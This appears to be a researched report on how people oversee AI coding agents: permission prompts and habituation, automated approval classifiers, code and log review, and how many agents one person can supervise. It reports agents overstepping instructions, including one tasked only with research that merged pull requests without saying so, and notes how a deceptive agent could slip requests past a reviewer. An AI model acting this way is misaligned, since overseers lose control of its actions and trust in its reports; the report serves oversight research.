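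It is uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary work. The testers had no stake in the purpose-built code and were paid to get through a session. Anthropic, which commissioned the study, wanted to replace the prompts. These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a working developer's detection rate, but they cast less doubt on the finding that the check did better than the testers. If developers working on their own projects caught such commands three times as often, they would still catch only 41%, less than half of what the check caught.

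The choice of commands is a bigger limitation, because a test of clearly dangerous ones leaves out cases that depend on what the user meant. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user, for example, had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. People should have an advantage in such cases if they read the approval prompt, because they know what they meant. Even these 52 actions leave out the mistakes that are hardest to notice, because they all come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

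Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check refused harmless actions in the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Earlier tests partly fill this gap for the automated check, which blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, but there is no such figure for the testers. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts in everyday use. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, then by the end of a long session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

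### A test in which people did better

People caught far more in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of errands and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action clearly distinguished between the two kinds, blocking 59.6% of the overreach and allowing 94.1% of the necessary actions.

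Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. More than a third of the requests overstepped the task, so participants had little chance to get used to harmless ones, and the day ended after 18 decisions. The overreach was also milder and more debatable. Most participants (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked 68% of the overreaching requests.

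Yan's second group tested whether people refuse more overreach when they are asked less often. A model let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overstepped. Participants approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action, a difference small enough to be chance. The prompts used the same neutral wording in both groups, so participants weren't told that a model had already picked these actions out.

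A third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, more than either other group. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so their sense of control is a poor measure of how much overreach they stopped.

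The group that approved everything spent 142 seconds on its 18 prompts, or about eight seconds per decision. Anthropic says developers can face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. At that pace, a developer would spend about 26 minutes answering 200 prompts, each a separate interruption.

### Do people get used to the prompts?

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Security researchers studied it in computer warnings long before coding agents existed. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues as showing that people give repeated warnings less attention over time. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which users gave limited attention to phone permission requests and understood them poorly, and research showing that a warning's design affects how people respond.

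The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with habituation, which some developers also notice in themselves. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

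The fall could have other causes. Testers may have been tired, or their vigilance may have faded as it does in other monitoring jobs. They may also have learned from experience, since seeing 50 harmless prompts is a good reason to expect the next to be harmless too. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 others may have differed from those who saw it earlier. For example, they may have approved prompts quickly and so got through more of them.

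Permission prompts also differ from the older warnings in ways that probably make it harder to stay attentive. A browser warning appears because something looks wrong with a particular site. In Manual mode, a permission prompt appears because the action is of a certain type, even if this instance is safe. A phone app asks for access to a named resource, whereas an agent may ask to run a command it has just composed. Salerno and colleagues note that the developer must judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the task. The text therefore changes with each prompt, even though the right answer is nearly always the same.

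### Who approves without reading?

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of developers said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Focusing on those requests is sensible, but it works only if people can see the danger at a glance. They can't see it in "python3 setup.py", and most of Anthropic's testers approved commands in which the danger was visible.

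Wu and colleagues, most of them at North Carolina State University, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. The researchers stress that approving without close review is not always a mistake, because some of these actions are familiar and low in risk.

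Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. However, developers who inspected *diffs*, the line-by-line displays of what has changed in the code, less often skipped close review when approving destructive commands, access to secrets or regulated data, or changes to live systems.

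Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The second group had only 46 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give agents riskier work may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, so the gap doesn't show that hearing of incidents makes people careless. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

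Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents had done.

Their reasons for stepping in suggest what they pay attention to. While 65% had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The gap may partly exist because agents probably misunderstand tasks far more often than they try something destructive. It also fits the high rejection rate for plans, since people can see in a plan that the agent has misunderstood the task.

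All these answers are self-reports. Wu and colleagues also did not ask about allow-rules, so some respondents may have been describing only the few actions that still needed their approval.

### When a model answers instead

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most other Claude apps on those plans. It is now also the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on business plans and through cloud providers. Users who had chosen another default generally kept it, and organisations with a special configuration for health data still start in Manual mode. The browser extension has made the same change in its newer side panel, where Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists "Automatically approve" as the default.

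Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit the project without review, and sends most other actions to a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to approve something. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about the actions it has flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude must look for a safer approach or ask the user.

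The effect of switching to auto mode on safety depends on how the user worked before. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any allow-rules broad enough to let any program run. Users who had such rules gain a check on commands that nobody was reviewing, and so do users who leave bypass mode. For someone who carefully read every prompt, Anthropic says the switch is "arguably a regression", and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The surveys and the planted test suggest that careful readers are a minority, but they may well be the people with the most to protect.

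According to company reports, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and the payroll company Gusto adopted it because prompts were leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely. At Gusto, the classifier has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, but it is unclear how much harm this prevented without knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

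Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

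Unlike the planted test, these sessions involved real projects, but the users had chosen their own mode. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic's launch announcement recommended using it in isolated environments. Anyone who followed that advice would have used Manual mode for work on live databases, where a mistake could be severe enough for Anthropic to count. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction if people used auto mode for longer and more ambitious jobs.

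The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also triggered a flag. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or say how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions followed an approval prompt and how many ran under an allow-rule. The comparison offers some reassurance that auto mode didn't make harm much more common, but it is weak evidence that the classifier caused the difference.

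OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. By default, Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands without asking, and it needs approval to act outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests. OpenAI says this changes the reviewer but gives the agent no additional permissions. By April 2026, Auto-review was on for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. This is close to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, but the two tests used different cases, and Trębacz and colleagues report no human score for comparison. They also warn that the reviewer never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox, and that an agent hiding its intentions could submit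 a request that looks harmless.

The code editor VS Code combines similar controls. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes approval levels for each chat session, automatic approval of terminal commands, and a sandbox that still restricts commands after the user approves them.

In the Codex snapshot, the 720 requests that would have interrupted a person fell to 3 under Auto-review. Claude Code likewise returns to prompting the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The few remaining prompts are much more likely to involve a real risk, and they are too rare for anyone to approve by habit. But they reach a user who may not have looked at the agent for an hour and must work out what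 it has been trying to do. In Yan's experiment, where a model also chose which actions to show people, they still approved nearly half of the ones that overstepped the task.

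## Who checks the code and the logs after the agent stops?

As agents ask for fewer approvals, the checks people make afterwards matter more. People can review the code an agent produced and the log of what it did. In public projects, researchers can see a good deal about who reviews the code but almost nothing about who reads the logs.

### What a log shows and a code change leaves out

Suppose the agent that fixed the online shop's postcode check had trouble running the tests. To find out why, it opened a file containing the payment provider's password, deleted the test database and restored it from a copy. Its pull request contains four changed lines. A reviewer couldn't tell from those lines that the agent had deleted and restored the database, or that the password had been sent to the company that runs the model.

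In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) gathered the logs of 635,886 agent runs between May 2025 and September 2026, nearly all by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Anyone can see the logs of public projects on GitHub, so *AgentLogs*, unlike SWE-chat, did not need volunteers. A reader of these logs can check which files the agent opened, whether it ran the tests and what it did when they failed.

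A reviewer has a lot to read, because the average run made about 46 tool calls and left about 119 log entries. More than a third of the tool calls used the command line, where an action can easily leave no trace in the code.

### How often do people send Copilot back to work?

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens after the agent stops. It covers 7,581 pull requests that Copilot opened after a developer assigned it an issue (a written bug report or request). All come from public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), and the data end in November 2025.

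In 58% of these pull requests, nobody asked Copilot for more work. The rest went through a median of two rounds of feedback and further work, though one went through 25. Projects merged 2,729 of the pull requests without such a request. In 62% of these, or about 1,700, the developer made no changes either, so the code was merged as Copilot wrote it. Those 1,700 were almost a third of all merged pull requests. Developers left no comments on 46% of the 2,729.

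These figures don't measure whether anyone read the code. Sohail and colleagues count an intervention only when someone tags "@copilot" in a comment. A developer who reads every line, finds nothing wrong and merges the change therefore counts the same as one who merges it unread.

Twenty pull requests that the researchers examined by hand show that the count is an imperfect measure of how closely people check the agent's work. In one, Copilot had edited 14 files. The developer closed the pull request without comment and later fixed the same issue by editing two files. That developer had probably looked at Copilot's work and rejected it, but the pull request counts as one without intervention. The two examples that developers merged without adding anything corrected typos, which take seconds to check. Developers who sent Copilot back to work had not necessarily read its code, since some requests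 only asked it to bring its work up to date with the rest of the project.

### Did people start reviewing more in 2026?

Sohail and colleagues drew their sample from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that Copilot, Codex, Claude Code and other agents opened on GitHub. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked for recorded reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev. They found no review for 61%, reviews only from AI systems for 23%, and visible human participation in the remaining 16%. Even that 16% includes comments such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and 28% of the human comments gave instructions to an agent.

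Pull requests written by people often get no visible human review either. In projects that had both kinds, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Agent-written code still gets less human attention in total, because a person who writes code has already thought about it before review.

Later figures suggest that merging agent-written pull requests without human review has become much rarer. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected the full pull-request histories of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones.

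The person who started the agent does much of this review. The averages below cover the whole study period and weight every project equally, so the share without review is higher than 12%.

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
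| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the person who started the agent took part in 25% of agent-written changes, while someone other than the author took part in 48% of human-written ones. But the developer who starts an agent did not write its code, and can reasonably count as an independent reviewer. Counted that way, 65.5% of agent-written changes had an independent reviewer, a higher share than for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible. Such a developer can catch errors in the code but is less likely to catch errors in the request. For example, someone who forgot to mention empty postcodes when assigning the task may forget them again when reviewing the code.

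Merging has also slowed. The median agent-written pull request in this sample took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human-written ones rose from about five hours to eight. The pull requests may have spent the extra hours waiting rather than being read.

Very fast merges are only slightly easier to interpret. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged agent-written pull requests in its main sample were merged within six minutes. Few people could review a substantial change in that time, but some developers may have read the code in the agent's own window before the pull request existed. This could help explain a difference between agents in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a study of 364 merged pull requests. People had given feedback or added changes in 29 of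 the 49 from Copilot, but in only one of the 167 from Codex.

Studies differ on whether agent-written pull requests get more discussion than human-written ones. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, half of the agent-written pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of the human-written ones. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports slightly more discussion of agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports more, but the difference is negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

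Maintainers who handled both agents' and people's code were sometimes stricter with the agents'. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), another account reviewed or commented on 89% of agent-written and 95% of human-written pull requests. But 61% of the human-written ones were merged without anyone else's approval, usually by their author, compared with 12% of the agent-written ones. Together, these studies don't support the common claim that people accept agents' code with little scrutiny but check each other's carefully.

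Reviewers may become less careful as they review more agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 28% of their earliest reviews to 42% of their latest, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

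Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They reason that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. But they measure inspection by counting comments, and reviewers comment mostly when they find something to criticise. If the agents had improved, equally careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. All four of the main agents were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. Their findings are compatible with the increase in review that Agarwal and colleagues found, since more changes could get a review while reviewers look at each one less closely.

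### What does an approval prove?

All these counts assume that a review from a person's account came from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a startup whose three engineers direct many agents at once. The company was preparing for a security audit and required each change to pass its tests and be approved by someone other than the author.

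Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes merged into the main version, excluding routine bot updates, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent. GitHub recorded both kinds of approval the same way and Manji kept no separate record, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a person had looked at.

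The other approvals did not necessarily involve close reading either. One of the two other engineers reported having agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checking their findings and deciding what to post. This engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line", and approving a change again after a routine update took "close to zero effort". This evidence comes from two people answering their manager's questions about one small company, but the problem could arise wherever agents use people's accounts. Some of the growth in human review in public projects could be agents posting under human names, and the public record would not show it.

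Openly automated review is also spreading. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research showing that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents. Since September 2026, approvals from GitHub's own AI reviewer can count towards the number a project requires. But according to studies cited in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), developers adopt AI suggestions far less often than human ones, possibly because more of the AI suggestions are wrong or trivial.

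Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the web hosting company used to require a person to approve every pull request in this codebase, more than 400 a week. When Vercel examined those approvals, it found that people had given over half of them without a comment and had "rubber-stamped" 18% in under five minutes. An agent now reviews and merges 58% of the pull requests alone, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. The human review that Vercel gave up was probably less thorough than its rule implied.

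### Does anyone open the logs?

No published study counts how often people open agents' logs. The AgentLogs tables include who started each run and what the agent did, but not who looked at the log afterwards. GitHub puts a link to each log on the pull request's page, so it could presumably count the visits, but it has not published any figures.

A company can store every log without anyone reading one. The closest evidence on whether people read them comes from interviews with 17 developers, in which Dhanorkar and colleagues found that most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning. Those who did look at reasoning or action logs mostly glanced at them. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers were giving agents fairly small tasks, so there was less to read than there would be after a run of several hours.

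Logs may also be deleted before someone needs them. Claude Code deletes its session records after about 30 days, which limited how far back Manji could trace who had done what. A developer who discovers an error two months after a merge may no longer be able to find out how the agent produced the code.

People can benefit from logs without reading them in full. In August 2026, an agent at Bashi AI was supposed only to do research and report back, but it merged two pull requests and opened a new one in place of a third. Manji recounts that the company learned of this from a routine query rather than from the agent's report. A regular search of the logs for merge commands would have found the merges.

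### How do developers cope with too much to read?

The Microsoft interviews give the best account of how people decide what to skip. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft. The researchers chose heavy users of agents, expecting less experienced users to find oversight harder.

Several developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One found it "easier to review test results" than to read the code. Another imagined a project in which people checked only the tests and never looked at the code again. Others treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One read the plan and the final result but said of everything in between, "I don't care what it does". Relying on the plan saves a lot of time, but an agent can depart from it even when the user has carefully approved it.

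Developers also skimmed, for example by checking the names of new functions or reading the agent's summary of its changes. One asked for a diagram of how data moved through a large change to see whether the main parts were in place. When the code was unfamiliar, some trusted the agent. One developer had reviewed every line of a feature they released in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The code "looked legit", but the developer admitted they couldn't judge Go well. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

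One developer, however, read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it behaved. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. Even developers who were willing to read the code found it slow. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding agent-written code to make a change as small as a new font size. Others pointed out that each correction creates more reading, because an agent asked to fix one thing may also alter something else.

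### Can tests replace reading?

Relying on tests may be sensible, because a test takes seconds and repeats the same check after every later change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of human review at lower cost, and that having people review agents' code delays delivery and gives only the appearance of assurance. When tests miss an error, users may report it sooner than a reviewer would have spotted it, and the developer can then undo the change.

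For many changes this argument is right. A simple calculation shows when reading is still worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a serious error remains after testing, *d* the chance that a reader would notice it, *L* the loss it would cause and *c* the cost of reading. Reading pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half an hour of reading costs $50, one change in a hundred still hides a serious error, and a reader would notice 30% of those errors. Reading is then worth paying for only if a serious error costs more than about $16,700. An error in a spelling correction would cost far less than that, but an error in how the shop charges its customers may not.

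Projects seem to review some kinds of change more than others, though not always the right ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merged some work unreviewed, 25% of agents' bug fixes and 69% of their changes to tests went in without human review. Although customers never use the tests, a mistake in one unread test can let errors through in many later changes if developers treat passing tests as proof that the code works.

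Tests catch only what their author thought to check. If an agent doesn't realise that an empty postcode is invalid, it can write code that accepts one and a test that expects the code to accept it. Test results can also mislead. At Bashi AI, an engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer but had passed in the official run, "green by luck". Earlier, a script had recorded four changes as passing when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before the merge.

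Both Bashi AI engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values, and least useful when they only read the code or confirmed what automated tests had already shown. This partly supports the case for testing over reading, but the engineers still had to think about what could go wrong and choose a test the agent had not already run.

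Relying on later use to reveal faults works best when people notice the faults and can undo them. Customers will soon complain if the checkout page rejects their postcodes. They are much less likely to notice that the shop's tax calculation is slightly wrong, or that changing a number in a web address would show them someone else's order. By the time anyone discovers faults like these, the shop may have sent out months of wrong invoices or exposed its customers' addresses.

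Testing or using the code doesn't reveal harm the agent did outside it. If the shop's agent exposes the payment password while fixing the postcode check, every test will still pass and the page will still work for customers. Unless someone checks the log, the shop may find out only when a stranger uses the password.

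## How much attention is left for each agent when one person runs several?

A developer running several agents has to divide their checking time among them, whether they check during the runs or afterwards. A few studies have recorded developers' screens to see how they spend their time.

### What do screen recordings show?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research organisation METR in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks that 16 developers carried out in their own open-source projects. The researchers labelled 143 hours of recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the 84 hours that passed quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and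 cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and they were idle somewhat more than when they worked without AI.

These figures are out of date. The developers worked between February and June 2025, mostly with the Cursor editor and models that answered quickly. One said he was "never waiting for more than like 20 seconds", which left little reason to walk away, though another used Twitter while waiting. Time counted as "idle" whenever nothing happened on the screen, so developers may have spent some of it reading. METR also discarded recordings whose length differed by more than 20% from the working time the developer reported, which may have removed some sessions in which people left the desk.

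METR began a second trial with 57 developers in August 2025 and found that the method no longer worked well. METR (2026) considers the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Some found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they often did unrelated work while the agent ran. Between 30% and 50% of all participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably underrepresents the work that people most readily hand to agents. METR's update gives no new breakdown of screen time.

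An older study, *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), timed checking more closely. In it, 21 programmers used the 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, and labeled recordings of their own work minutes after finishing. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, and waiting took 4.2%. When programmers accepted a suggestion planning to check it later, they went on to edit it 53% of the time, compared with 18% for suggestions they had checked before accepting.

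The 22% and 9% figures come from different settings, so the drop doesn't show that developers became less careful. Copilot suggested new code whenever programmers paused, in sessions that averaged 12 minutes, whereas METR's tasks took about two hours and included plenty of work without AI.

Recordings of people supervising today's agents are scarce. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 37 participants fixed bugs with help from a peer or GitHub Copilot, which is quite different from leaving an agent to work for half an hour. *GAZEAIDE* (2026) records which code a developer looks at during AI-assisted work. Researchers could use a tool like this to measure attention in real time, but nobody seems to have published such a measurement for long-running agents.

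### How soon do people come back?

Without recordings, the best proxy for attention is the time between the agent's last action and the user's next message. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the daily research work of 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026.

| | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
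| Agent's work on one request | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Gap before the next message | 1.4 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 20.6 minutes | 13.9 hours |

Zhu and colleagues label the gaps "human thinking", but calculate them from timestamps alone. In a 20-minute gap, the developer of the online shop could have read the new code, tried the checkout page, answered another agent or eaten lunch. The gaps make up 92% of total session time. When the researchers cap each gap at an hour, the share falls to 64%, so the estimate of "thinking" time depends heavily on when one assumes the person has left. At least half the sessions contain only one request and therefore no gap.

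A short gap shows that someone was close by when the agent stopped. In half the gaps, the developer sent another message within a minute and a half, including any time spent reading the answer. But they may not have watched the run, since they could have returned from other work after a notification. A quick reply also doesn't prove that they had thought about the answer. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described staying active in a conversation with an AI without necessarily reasoning about its content.

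The running times also include some time spent waiting for people. When Claude Code asks a question through its built-in tool, TraceLab counts the time until the user answers as part of the tool call. Permission prompts could also have lengthened the running times, and the Codex logs can be used to estimate roughly how often. In 90% of the timed tool calls, no more than 0.24 seconds passed beyond the tool's own running time, which is too short for a person to read and approve a command.

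Even a developer with a single agent would struggle to read everything it writes. The agents in TraceLab produced 186.9 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 2,783 hours of work, or about 19 per second. That is about three and a half times ordinary reading speed, which *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 5.3 tokens per second. Some of those tokens are hidden reasoning, and people can skim, but each additional agent produces more text to read.

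### How many agents do people run at once?

The best measurement covers only seven people. METR (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. While at least one agent was active, six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 active agents, not counting helpers started by other agents. The heaviest user averaged 2.32, although he often had ten or more terminal windows open and some of his agents ran for one to three hours or longer. The number of open windows can therefore be much higher than the number of agents at work.

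Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft Research. Most ran two to four agent sessions at once, and three was the most common number. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who had delegated small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions. These numbers describe enthusiasts, because the invitation asked for people with extensive experience of running several sessions.

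Larger datasets don't count agents per person. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 40.2% of 2,807 projects had at least two agent-written pull requests open at the same time. Different people may have started those agents, and a pull request can stay open for days after the agent has finished. OpenAI's daily running totals for its own staff don't show how many agents ran at any one time.

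The evidence on how people manage bigger fleets is only anecdotal. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post for Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who opens three or four sessions and will "just check in when I need to". In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a computer that starts agents on eight projects five times a day. He says nothing merges without him. One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 within a few hours. Four uninterrupted hours would have given him about seven minutes for each, which is not long for an unfamiliar change, although automated tests and an AI reviewer had already checked the code.

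### The fan-out rule

Robotics researchers worked on the same problem two decades ago. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) defines fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once. This number depends on how long a robot can work alone and how much attention it needs each time it stops.

Let *N* be the neglect time, during which an agent works without anyone attending to it, and *I* the interaction time, in which the person reads the result and gives the next instruction. One full cycle lasts *N* + *I*, and the agent needs the person for *I* of it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call an agent's share of its user's attention the "robot attention demand":

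attention demand = *I* ÷ (*N* + *I*)

The person can keep adding agents until these shares add up to all of their time:

fan-out = (*N* + *I*) ÷ *I* = *N* ÷ *I* + 1

If each agent runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one developer can manage 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 agents. She spends two minutes on the first agent, then two on the second, and so on. When she has restarted the sixth, twelve minutes have passed and the first has just stopped again.

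At that limit, she is fully occupied with stopped agents and watches none of them while it runs. Real-time attention falls to zero even though she never takes a break. With fewer agents she has some time to spare, and the same figures give the most real-time attention she could pay if she spent every spare minute watching one agent or another:

| Agents | Minutes serving stopped agents, per 12-minute cycle | Minutes left for watching | Highest possible real-time attention |
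|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 40% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Three agents, for example, run for a total of 30 minutes per cycle, and the person running them has six minutes left to watch them, so she can watch at most a fifth of their running time. Adding the second agent causes most of the loss, because it cuts the maximum share she can watch by more than half.

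Actual attention is probably lower, because people add agents to fill their spare minutes. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed consistently started extra sessions when they would otherwise have been waiting. One who runs "five or six things at a time" is "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Ten of the 14 arranged their windows so they could check every session at a glance, but they could often learn little from a glance. Two of them watched the small spinning symbol on each tab, which shows that an agent is running but not what it is doing.

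The rule's result depends on the numbers put into it. If the developer spends 20 minutes reviewing each ten-minute run, the fan-out is 1.5, so she has no room for a second agent. If she spends 30 seconds on each result, the fan-out is 21. A person can therefore run more agents by checking each one less.

Longer runs also raise the fan-out, even if the person spends just as long at each stop. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. If someone spends two minutes at each stop, increasing the running time between stops from two minutes to 18 would raise the fan-out from 2 to 10.

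TraceLab gives a rough idea of the fan-out that is feasible in ordinary use. If the median gap of 1.4 minutes stands in for interaction time, a median request of 38 seconds gives a fan-out of about 1.5, and a 90th-percentile request of 6.4 minutes gives 5.6. The second figure is probably too high, since longer runs tend to leave more to read. Still, the estimates suggest that running several agents makes sense mainly for long turns, when more can also go wrong before anyone looks.

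Olsen and Wood distinguish activity time, which is how long a robot can act before it needs a new command, from how long a person can trust it without supervision. Suppose a coding agent can work for an hour, but its user would trust it unwatched for only ten minutes. If each interaction takes two minutes, the fan-out is 31 based on the hour but only 6 based on the ten minutes. Running times from logs roughly measure activity time, so they can't show how many agents a person can supervise safely.

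### Waiting and switching

The calculation so far assumes that agents stop one after another at regular intervals. In practice, two may finish together while the developer is busy with a third. A textbook queueing model of one mechanic looking after several machines can be used to estimate the resulting delays. If six agents still average ten minutes of work and two minutes of attention per cycle, but these times vary at random, each agent waits almost three minutes per cycle on average before the developer reaches it. The agents get through about a fifth less work than the simple rule predicts, even though no agent needs her for about a fifth of the time.

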